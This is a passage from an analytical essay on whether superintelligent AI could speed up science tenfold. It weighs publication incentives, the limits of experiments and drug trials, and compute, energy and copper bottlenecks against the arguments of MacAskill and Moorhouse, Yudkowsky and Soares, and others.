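arXiv restricted some submissions because it could not expand its capacity to review them quickly enough, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of science to a highway held up by its toll booths. The doubling in submissions is good evidence that AI has made papers easier to produce and that volunteers can't keep up, but it is almost no evidence of whether discovery has sped up or slowed down.

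### Better predictions and new theories

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will keep flawed theories in use for longer. Scientists traditionally start from a hypothesis about what produces their data, whereas most AI models learn to predict new data from old. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the geocentric model of the universe, in which the planets and the Sun circle the Earth. When a planet wasn't where the model predicted, astronomers added an epicycle, a small circle on top of the planet's main one. With enough circles the model could match almost any repeating path, so astronomers could keep improving its predictions without suspecting that the Earth moves.

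If two theories predict the same observations equally well, scientists can't use accuracy to choose between them, however much data they have. They have to prefer the simpler theory or find a new kind of observation for which the two make different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model became excellent at predicting orbits but did not learn the law of gravity that explains them. That law also applies to falling stones and spacecraft, which were not in the training data.

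Narayanan and Kapoor say the Sun-centred model won because it was far simpler, but Copernicus's version needed epicycles too, and new observations also helped it win. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's, which the old geocentric model did not allow. Accurate predictions can also help overturn a theory by exposing its small failures. Nineteenth-century astronomers predicted Mercury's path so well that they noticed a tiny drift, which Newton's theory could not explain but Einstein's later did.

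In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, James Evans and Qianyue Hao, two of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, similarly call for AI that helps scientists sense and test things they couldn't before, as well as think better. This is close to Amodei's view that most great discoveries in biology are new ways of measuring or altering living things.

This argument seems right about prediction tools, but it is much weaker when applied to superintelligence. A superintelligence would by definition be better than the best human scientists at inventing theories and at designing observations to choose between them, though someone would still have to make those observations.

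### Answers that nobody understands

Narayanan and Kapoor see human understanding as the real product of research and solved problems as a route to it. They take an example from the mathematician William Thurston, who early in his career proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston's papers were hard to follow, and he had already proved the results that would have earned others credit. He thought neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed.

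AI could have the same effect on many fields at once, and in 2026 mathematicians began to fear that it was happening to theirs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they explained, solving a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warned that producing answers ever faster, without this slow process, could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

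OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, gave mathematicians good reason to trust the answer before they had worked out the argument for it. The company released it in September 2026 with a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

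In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that this should matter to people who only want to use the results. They can't simply request answers as they need them, he says, because people who don't understand a subject rarely ask the question whose answer would help them most. He adds that current AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often so messy that they are miserable to read.

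Not all mathematicians agree that understanding comes first. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He is a Fields medallist himself, and he did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its attitude was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand. Some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

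The objection is even weaker outside mathematics, because a cure works whether or not anybody understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that pure mathematics may be an extreme case, and that in fields such as weather forecasting and materials synthesis the goal is a practical result. Doctors did still have to know that aspirin worked, but people can do without an explanation if they have some other reason to trust a result, such as a clinical trial or a computer-checked proof.

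### How much applies to superintelligence

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was about the language models of July 2025, whereas the AI leaders it criticised were talking about very different future systems. The publication studies have the same limitation. Most of Hao and colleagues' data predate language models, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before models that reason at length arrived. Both studies also describe people who needed papers for their careers. The findings would probably be much the same whether or not superintelligence would accelerate science, so they provide little evidence either way.

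Superintelligence could also help scientists check and understand research. Reviewing papers, repeating analyses, correcting code and explaining results are all cognitive tasks, and scientists need a great deal of help with them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and that none of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI led to a clinically useful tool. They mention projects that already use AI to find mistakes in papers. Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the *Science* study, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to see whether language models can pick out the better and more rigorous articles. If they can, the main mechanism proposed for a slowdown no longer applies.

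People might still insist on checking every result themselves, and Amdahl's law would then limit the speed-up. If checking a result took people a tenth as much work as producing it themselves, research could speed up at most tenfold. If AI's results were so obscure that checking them took half as much work as producing them, the limit would be twofold. Clearer explanations would raise the limit, and so would accepting checks by machines, as mathematicians already can with Lean.

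Cohn argues that nobody comes to understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher. If better teaching let people learn three times as fast, each person's understanding could grow at most three times as fast, however much AI had discovered. By the medallists' standard, then, a century of progress in a decade looks very unlikely, even if AI produced a century's worth of cures and machines in that time.

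Incentives might not improve by themselves either. If universities and funders kept rewarding papers, people would use superintelligence to write papers. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply to the medallists appears alongside Nguyen's, finds it strange that institutions would reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor see some hope, because universities may have to stop counting papers once they take almost no effort to write.

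They expect scientific norms to catch up in the long run, so in this part of their objection they predict a delay rather than a permanent limit. But a delay matters a great deal when the claim covers only ten years. If science spent the first five years at its normal pace while institutions adjusted, it would have to run at 19 times that pace for the other five to complete a century of progress.

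## Whether reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

A tumour in a mouse takes weeks to grow, and institutions can't shorten that by changing their rules. This is incompressible time, meaning time that a research step takes regardless of the intelligence applied to it. Even a superintelligence with excellent robots would have to wait, unless it could work out the result without the experiment or find a quicker way to get it.

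### How thinking could reduce the waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claims about how far thinking can replace experiments. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. They accept, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on the book's website, that minds thinking a thousand times as fast as people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast, because they would sometimes have to wait for experimental results.

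But they argue that thinking can also shorten the wait for experimental results. A fast thinker might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one and use extra thought to separate the results. It might also build tools that speed up the experiments. For example, it could order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one. Or it might skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

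MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar but more cautious case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They write that AI researchers could re-examine existing data, and that high-quality simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. Where an experiment was still essential, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing it and analysing the results. They concede that some experiments have to be done in sequence, and that drug trials in people are hard to speed up.

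Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, as an example of people who kept finding and removing bottlenecks. The project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They write that most of the mapping happened in the final two years, thanks to better methods and equipment, but the fastest stretch came somewhat earlier. The share of the genome in draft form rose from under 10% to over 90% in about 15 months in 1999 and 2000. Correcting the draft and closing most of the gaps then took nearly three more years.

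Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only about 1.15 times as fast. Later progress is much better evidence for their view, since a laboratory can now read a person's genome in less than a day. But DNA sequencing was unusually easy to speed up. Machines can read millions of fragments at once, and nobody has to wait for an organism to grow or fall ill, as they might when studying how a gene affects people's health at seventy.

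### What Einstein took from observation

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the favourite example of a discovery made by thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Einstein reached it by combining a deep understanding of the mathematics with years of concentration and thought experiments, not just by collecting data. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say the theory was clearly correct before anyone tested it on new observations, because it explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit.

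The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but Newton's theory left about 45 arcseconds per century unexplained, give or take five (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) uses surviving notes to trace how Einstein compared his own theory with this number. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of general relativity accounted for only 18 arcseconds, but he kept the draft. In November 1915 his new equations gave 43, and he then listed the draft's result of 18 among his reasons for abandoning it.

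Einstein needed few observations, but they were very good. Measurements of Mercury's orbit went back to the seventeenth century. He also relied on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had confirmed with extremely sensitive balances.

Einstein's reasoning also went wrong before he finished general relativity. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly half of what the finished theory gives. The First World War stopped a German expedition from checking this during the eclipse of 1914. A successful measurement would have contradicted him. British astronomers measured the bending in 1919, and their results supported the finished theory's figure of 1.75 arcseconds. This test came three and a half years after the finished theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the gap as eight years, which is the time since the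 incorrect 1911 prediction.

They are right, though, that old data can confirm a new theory. Under Bayes' rule, confirmation depends on how probable the data are on each hypothesis, not on when somebody collected them. Einstein's equations gave the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment, as a theoretical physicist points out in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), so the usual worry that a theorist may have adjusted the theory to fit known data does not apply there.

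The harder problem is that the old data allowed another explanation. In 1846 astronomers explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and they soon found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit and called the proposed planet Vulcan. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity to argue that language models cannot invent truly new explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that an AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would also have added the extra planet. A superintelligence might well have thought of curved spacetime too, but in 1860 it would have had good reason to take Vulcan seriously, and the quickest way to find out whether the planet existed was to look for it.

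The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a precedent for building for several hypotheses at once. General relativity implies that clocks in GPS orbits run slightly faster than clocks on the ground, and some people working on the system doubted that this would happen. The engineers gave a test satellite launched in 1977 a switch that turned a correction for the effect on and off, according to AIP's *Article spotlight* (2026), which summarises research by the historian David Kaiser. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, and it gained 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5, according to the physicist Neil Ashby's *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*. They then switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly say that, because of the doubts, the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

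The switch meant that nobody had to settle the argument before launch, but it dealt with only one yes-or-no question. Ten independent yes-or-no questions would require a device that works in 1,024 different situations, and a drug can't have a switch for each way a patient's body might respond.

### What existing data leave open

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the video could not even establish Newton's theory. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with lead balls of about 160 kg, inside an enclosure that kept out draughts, to measure the attraction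 between objects in a laboratory. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's article are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

titotal accepts that an AI with all the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. A real superintelligence would have those results, since it could read everything scientists have published. The apple is therefore a good argument against deduction from almost nothing, but it doesn't show how much more the published data could reveal.

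Sometimes the published data are not enough. Physicists have several candidates for a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum physics, but no experiment that picks one. The physicist in Science 2.0 argues that AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, but that it would still have to be tested against data nobody has collected. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposal for a new approach, produced with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The proposal reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. But two older candidates, string theory and loop quantum gravity, can also reproduce that formula in at least some cases, so this success can't show which approach is right.

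Simulation is limited in a different way, by how much computers can store and calculate. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary materials, but storing the exact state of just 28 electrons, on a grid with ten points in each direction, would take about 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead and compare them with measurements to learn when to trust them. Superintelligence would probably find better approximations, though nobody knows how much better. For some systems there may be no shortcut, and even someone who knows the rules may have to follow them step by step to see what the system will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

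AI's best-known successes at replacing laboratory work depended on earlier laboratory work. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took about 100,000 years of PhD students' work to produce. AI weather forecasting relies on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways to combine them with measurements. When scientists have such data, AI can make predictions in seconds that used to take months. Otherwise, somebody has to collect the data first, although a superintelligence might need much less.

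### How much of a project is waiting

Duraisamy divides what slows science down into five types: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. He expects AI to greatly speed up insight and routine labour, partly speed up experiments, data and verification, and hardly speed up infrastructure and capital at all. He guesses that AI could do 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which by Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times, because companies still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and replace their fleets. He acknowledges that these shares are rough and could change if AI finds ways around the physical obstacles.

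Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, made more systematic estimates for biomedicine. They divided a project into nine tasks. Eight are mainly cognitive, from reading the literature to getting the paper published, and the ninth, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They then searched studies published up to March 2025 and found 20 reported speedups in 16 publications.

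The figures fell into two groups. Most of the lower ones were below 3, so Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated a twofold speed-up for the AI of the time. The higher ones came from heavily automated systems doing narrow tasks. One AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, which takes a human editor 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who does two a day. From the higher figures, Hebenstreit and colleagues took upper estimates of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones.

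These upper estimates are weaker than they look, because some of the reported gains are projections or companies' own figures. An AI-guided protein engineering project took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve. The speed-up of roughly 15 to 50 times reported for the same method is its developers' estimate of what was possible under ideal conditions. The robot chemist also got much of its advantage from working day and night on 16 samples at once, which increases the number of experiments more than it shortens each one.

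Hebenstreit and colleagues then combined the estimates in a formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + incompressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including three months of biological waiting. At the upper estimates, the cognitive work shrinks to 0.24 months and the nine months of compressible physical work to 0.36. Adding the three months of waiting gives 3.6 months, so the project goes ten times as fast. Waiting grows from a twelfth of the project to five-sixths. Even with infinitely fast AI and robots, the project would take three months, so the speed-up could never exceed 36 ÷ 3, or 12.

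The outcome therefore depends heavily on the three-month figure, which Hebenstreit and colleagues chose for illustration. The table keeps the rest of their example and changes only how much of the physical work consists of waiting.

| Waiting in a 36-month project | Everything else 2× faster | Upper estimates (100× and 25×) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.9× | 21× | 36× |
| 3 months | 1.8× | 10× | 12× |
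| 6 months | 1.7× | 5.6× | 6× |
| 12 months | 1.5× | 2.9× | 3× |

The amount of waiting makes little difference to the speed-up with the AI of early 2025, but almost entirely determines it with very fast AI. At the upper estimates, a project with a year of waiting can't go even three times as fast. Further improvements in AI would hardly help unless they reduced the waiting itself. In the three-month example, making both the AI and the robots another ten times faster raises the speed-up from 10 to just under 12, while a new method that halved the waiting would raise it to 17.

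Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed that scientists would keep running the same kinds of experiment, and deliberately left out simulations that replace experiments and AI that reduces the number needed. Their ceiling is therefore no argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to bring those changes. If the three months were three one-month experiments in a row, an AI that guessed right the first time might need only one.

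In another respect the tenfold figure is too high, because it includes ethics approval and publication in the cognitive work that AI could make 100 times as fast. Much of the time these steps take is not spent thinking. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers typically spend about six hours on a paper in each round. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. If it still took 50 days, the project would last about 5.2 months and the speed-up would be about seven.

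Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led that were published in leading journals. These projects had taken six years on average, twice as long as the example, and cognitive tasks took up 73% of that time. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the upper estimate was too high, as did seven of the eight for carrying out experiments and seven of the eight for coming up with hypotheses. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval, writing and publication. One remarked that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit.

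Eight people are far too few to represent biomedicine, as Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers willing to answer such a survey may not be typical. Their answers also don't give an estimate, because someone who thinks 100 times is too high may believe in 50 times or in two. But the researchers know how their own experiments work, so their views on waiting deserve more weight than their views on whether a future AI could think of good hypotheses.

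### Drug trials

Drug development includes some of the longest waits in science. A phase 1 trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, researchers look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who study drug development costs, estimated in 2016 that these phases take about 20, 30 and 31 months, and that regulators' review adds another 16. The total is about eight years, not counting the search for the drug.

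So far AI has shortened the search for drugs more than the trials. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, reported going from discovery to a candidate for preclinical testing in 18 months instead of the usual five to six years or more, which is more than three times as fast. But if the eight years of trials and review stayed the same, the total would fall from about 13.5 years to 9.5, making the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

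The drug, rentosertib, has since shown some promise in patients. In a phase 2 trial in China, published in 2025, 71 people took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. Only 18 people received the highest dose, so larger trials have to confirm the benefit.

Although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, the trial lasted more than a year, partly because patients joined at different times. Much of a trial's length goes into finding hospitals and patients, collecting records and analysing results. This work could be sped up, which supports Amodei's view that trials could be much faster. But phase 3 trials for pulmonary fibrosis usually follow each patient's lung function for 52 weeks. Even if everything else were instant, phase 2 followed by phase 3 would still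 take about 15 months.

Researchers can sometimes shorten this follow-up by measuring something that changes sooner. Trials of HIV drugs became much faster once regulators accepted the amount of virus in the blood as evidence, because researchers no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. But such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. A superintelligence might have understood the heart well enough to foresee this. But the doctors' reasoning had also seemed sound, and it took a trial to show that it was wrong.

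Better reasoning might help most in choosing which drugs to test. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, even if each trial took just as long. Early results are mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate, but in phase 2 only four of ten had, which is about normal. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules and not at choosing which biological mechanisms to target. The systems that produced these molecules were much weaker than those of 2026.

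### How the sciences differ, and what would settle the point

Mathematics needs no experiments, so it is hardly slowed by physical processes that can't be sped up. Chemistry is an intermediate case. Many reactions take minutes or hours, and robots can run them side by side, so even research that relies on trial and error could go much faster. Some physics is similar. At Yale University, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms and can do in one night the work a human would do in a week, according to The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

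Medical researchers have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment, although AI could help a great deal in choosing which treatments are worth testing. Amodei noted that particle physicists are short of data rather than theories. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012, after the world's largest accelerator had started running.

The "Einstein test" offers one way to find out how far thought can replace experiment. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed judging AI by whether it can produce insights as disruptive as relativity. One version would give an AI only what people knew before a great discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. According to Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, the Machina Mirabilis project tried this with knowledge from the early twentieth century, and its AI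 found neither relativity nor quantum physics. But such failures reveal little about superintelligence, because AI models trained only on old texts are still small. The largest one listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

Passing the test would prove less than it seems to, because general relativity is famous partly because reasoning went unusually far ahead of experiment. A fairer test would be to predict the results of experiments that nobody has finished, such as several hundred phase 2 drug trials. Roughly two-thirds of drugs fail at this stage, so always predicting failure would be right about two-thirds of the time. If an AI were right 95% of the time, including for drugs that work in new ways, researchers could skip most of the trials that now end in failure. If an AI that clearly outperformed the best scientists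 at everything else still did little better than always predicting failure, this would be strong evidence that medicine needs facts that only patients can provide.

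## Whether compute, energy, laboratories and money would set the limit

Running a thousand well-designed experiments requires laboratories, equipment and electricity, and a superintelligence would need chips to think. All of these are limited, but in different ways.

Some limits are absolute. The Earth contains only so much copper, and the laws of physics set a minimum on the energy a machine can use. Other limits can be raised only slowly, because power stations, chip factories, laboratories and large instruments each take months or years to build. And some limits exist because people choose them. A government that refuses a permit for a power line, or keeps its research budget small, could quickly reverse that decision.

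A limit on how large something can become need not affect how fast it grows over one decade. Copper might run out after industry had grown twentyfold, for example, without slowing the first few doublings. Progress can also be slow where no such limit exists. No law of physics prevents people from building a hundred more particle accelerators, but if each takes fifteen years to build, none will produce a result within the decade.

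### If computing power stayed fixed

Computing power determines how many AI systems can do research at once. AI research also needs it for experiments, which usually involve training a model. If AI research stalled for lack of chips, the AI systems doing research in every other field would stop improving too.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from the group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, sets out this argument in order to answer it. Suppose an AI company gains any number of AI researchers but no extra chips. The pace of its research is then

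rate of progress = [½*K*^θ + ½*L*^θ]^(1/θ)

Here *K* is computing power and *L* is the amount of thinking, both measured relative to today, and the halves weight them equally. As before, θ is the strength of the bottleneck. If θ is below zero, *L*^θ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so with *K* fixed at 1 the rate can never exceed 0.5^(1/θ). At θ = −0.2 that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited superintelligent researchers would make AI research only about 30 times as fast as it is today.

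| θ | 1,000 times the thinking, fixed compute | Unlimited thinking, fixed compute | Unlimited thinking, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0× | 2× | 4× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.7× | 11× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× | 64× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× | 2,048× |

The last column shows why Jones's ceiling had a different exponent, (1 − θ)/θ instead of 1/θ. He fixed the budget but let a laboratory move money to whatever was scarce. If a company had been spending half its budget on thinking and thinking became free, it could buy twice as much computing power, which would double the ceiling, assuming chips were still available at the old price.

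A tenfold speed-up would still be possible with a ceiling of 32, although it would take about a thousand times as much thinking. It would be impossible with a ceiling of 5.7. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had suggested a θ of about −0.4, a figure from a study of American manufacturing.

Forethought gives several reasons for doubting that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while AI might multiply thinking many thousandfold. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. They also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, presumably because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within weeks. AI research can also advance in several ways, such as better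 tools around existing models, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

The best reply is that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number would stay fixed. Forethought responds that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

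Forethought also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and largely for this reason settles on a θ between −0.2 and 0. That reason is much weaker, because it uses an opinion about the ceiling to choose the θ that determines the ceiling. The note ends by giving a 10–40% chance that software alone could, in under a year, improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. A tenfold speed-up of science doesn't require such extreme progress.

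### What the data on AI companies can settle

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking and computing power replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so the amount the companies bought per employee shows how readily they substituted one for the other.

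In the first analysis, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.6 and implies no ceiling. The second analysis accounted for the growing size of the leading models by using the number of experiments near that size, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases. Whether the data support no bottleneck or a total one therefore depends on whether the analysis accounts for the growth in model size.

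Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the weaknesses of the data. They had no yearly figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used to train models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second analysis.

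Other evidence suggests that fixed computing power would be an obstacle. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. This weakens Forethought's point about the past decade, since researchers were finding those algorithms on ever larger computers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* whether doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, which is the condition for self-improvement to accelerate. Their estimates fell on both sides of that threshold. Allowing for fixed computing power cut the estimates to a third, putting them all below it.

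Cunningham and colleagues studied the same question using recent models. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also think the productivity gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out acceleration soon. The bottleneck itself has not been measured, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published in October, leaves it to future research.

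All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is reasonable for a few months but not for ten years. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose AI software stopped improving once AI matched the research effort of all human scientists, and the computing power for running it only doubled each year. AI research effort would still grow a thousandfold in a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic equation, that would produce about 80 years of progress, or about 46 if physical inputs did not grow. So a compute bottleneck in AI research could prevent a century of progress in a decade, but would still allow a large speed-up.

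The number of AI researchers does not look like an early limit either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, compared with about ten million human researchers. A superintelligence might need more memory per copy than today's models, and companies will use most of those chips for other things, but a small share of the chips would still be enough to run more copies than there are human researchers.

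### Energy and copper for a hundredfold expansion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that natural resources would allow enormous growth. People produce about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. They conclude that solar power from less than 2% of the area of the oceans or deserts could increase the world's energy use a hundredfold.

A footnote gives an estimate of the copper needed to cover two per cent of the oceans with solar panels. That area is 7.2 million square kilometres and, at 500 watts per square metre, would supply 3.6 billion megawatts. A solar plant contains about 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so the panels would need 20 billion tonnes. Known reserves, other discovered deposits and estimates of undiscovered ones total only 6.6 billion tonnes.

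The calculation underestimates the area and copper needed, for two reasons. It assumes that panels capture all the sunlight, while ordinary panels turn only a fifth to a quarter of it into electricity. It also uses peak power where it should use average power. Full sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, but a sunny place averages about 250 over days, nights and seasons. Panels that are 20% efficient would therefore supply about 50 watts per square metre on average. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 million megawatts, so a hundredfold increase would need 40 million square kilometres of panels, equal to 11% of the area of the oceans or more than four times that of the Sahara. The figure of 5.5 tonnes applies to a plant's peak output, which is about four times its average, so the copper needed rises to 44 billion tonnes.

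MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that better mining could extract copper from ordinary rock. They weaken their own case by writing that 15% of the copper in the continental crust would be enough, when their figures imply 0.015%. They also understate the mass of the crust tenfold. The Earth clearly has enough copper, but ordinary rock contains only about 60 grams per tonne, roughly a hundredth of the concentration in the ores that companies mine today. It is probably easier to replace copper with aluminium, which many power cables already use.

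Heat would be a harder limit to overcome. A hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, if the extra energy came from nuclear plants or from solar farms in space.

But a century of progress doesn't require a hundredfold increase in energy use, which grew roughly tenfold over the past century. Another tenfold increase from solar power alone would take about 4 billion tonnes of copper, which is less than the known and expected deposits hold. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so extracting that much at the same rate would take more than 170 years. Over a single decade, the speed of mining is therefore a much tighter limit than the amount of copper in the ground.

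Research itself needs much less energy. The Information reports that the consultancy McKinsey projects data centres could demand 156 gigawatts by 2030. Even running at full power all year, they would use less than 5% of the electricity the world now generates. Energy is therefore unlikely to be an absolute limit on AI research effort, although a particular data centre may wait years for a grid connection.

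### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster science to lead to an "industrial explosion". Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers to run them. If AI and robots could do the work, factories could build more factories and the robots, mines and power plants they need.

In their example, a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and three-quarters of the factories work on expansion. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every 2.5 years and grows sixteenfold in a decade. They base the two-year figure on the one to three years that power plants and advanced factories now take to build, not counting the time for permits.

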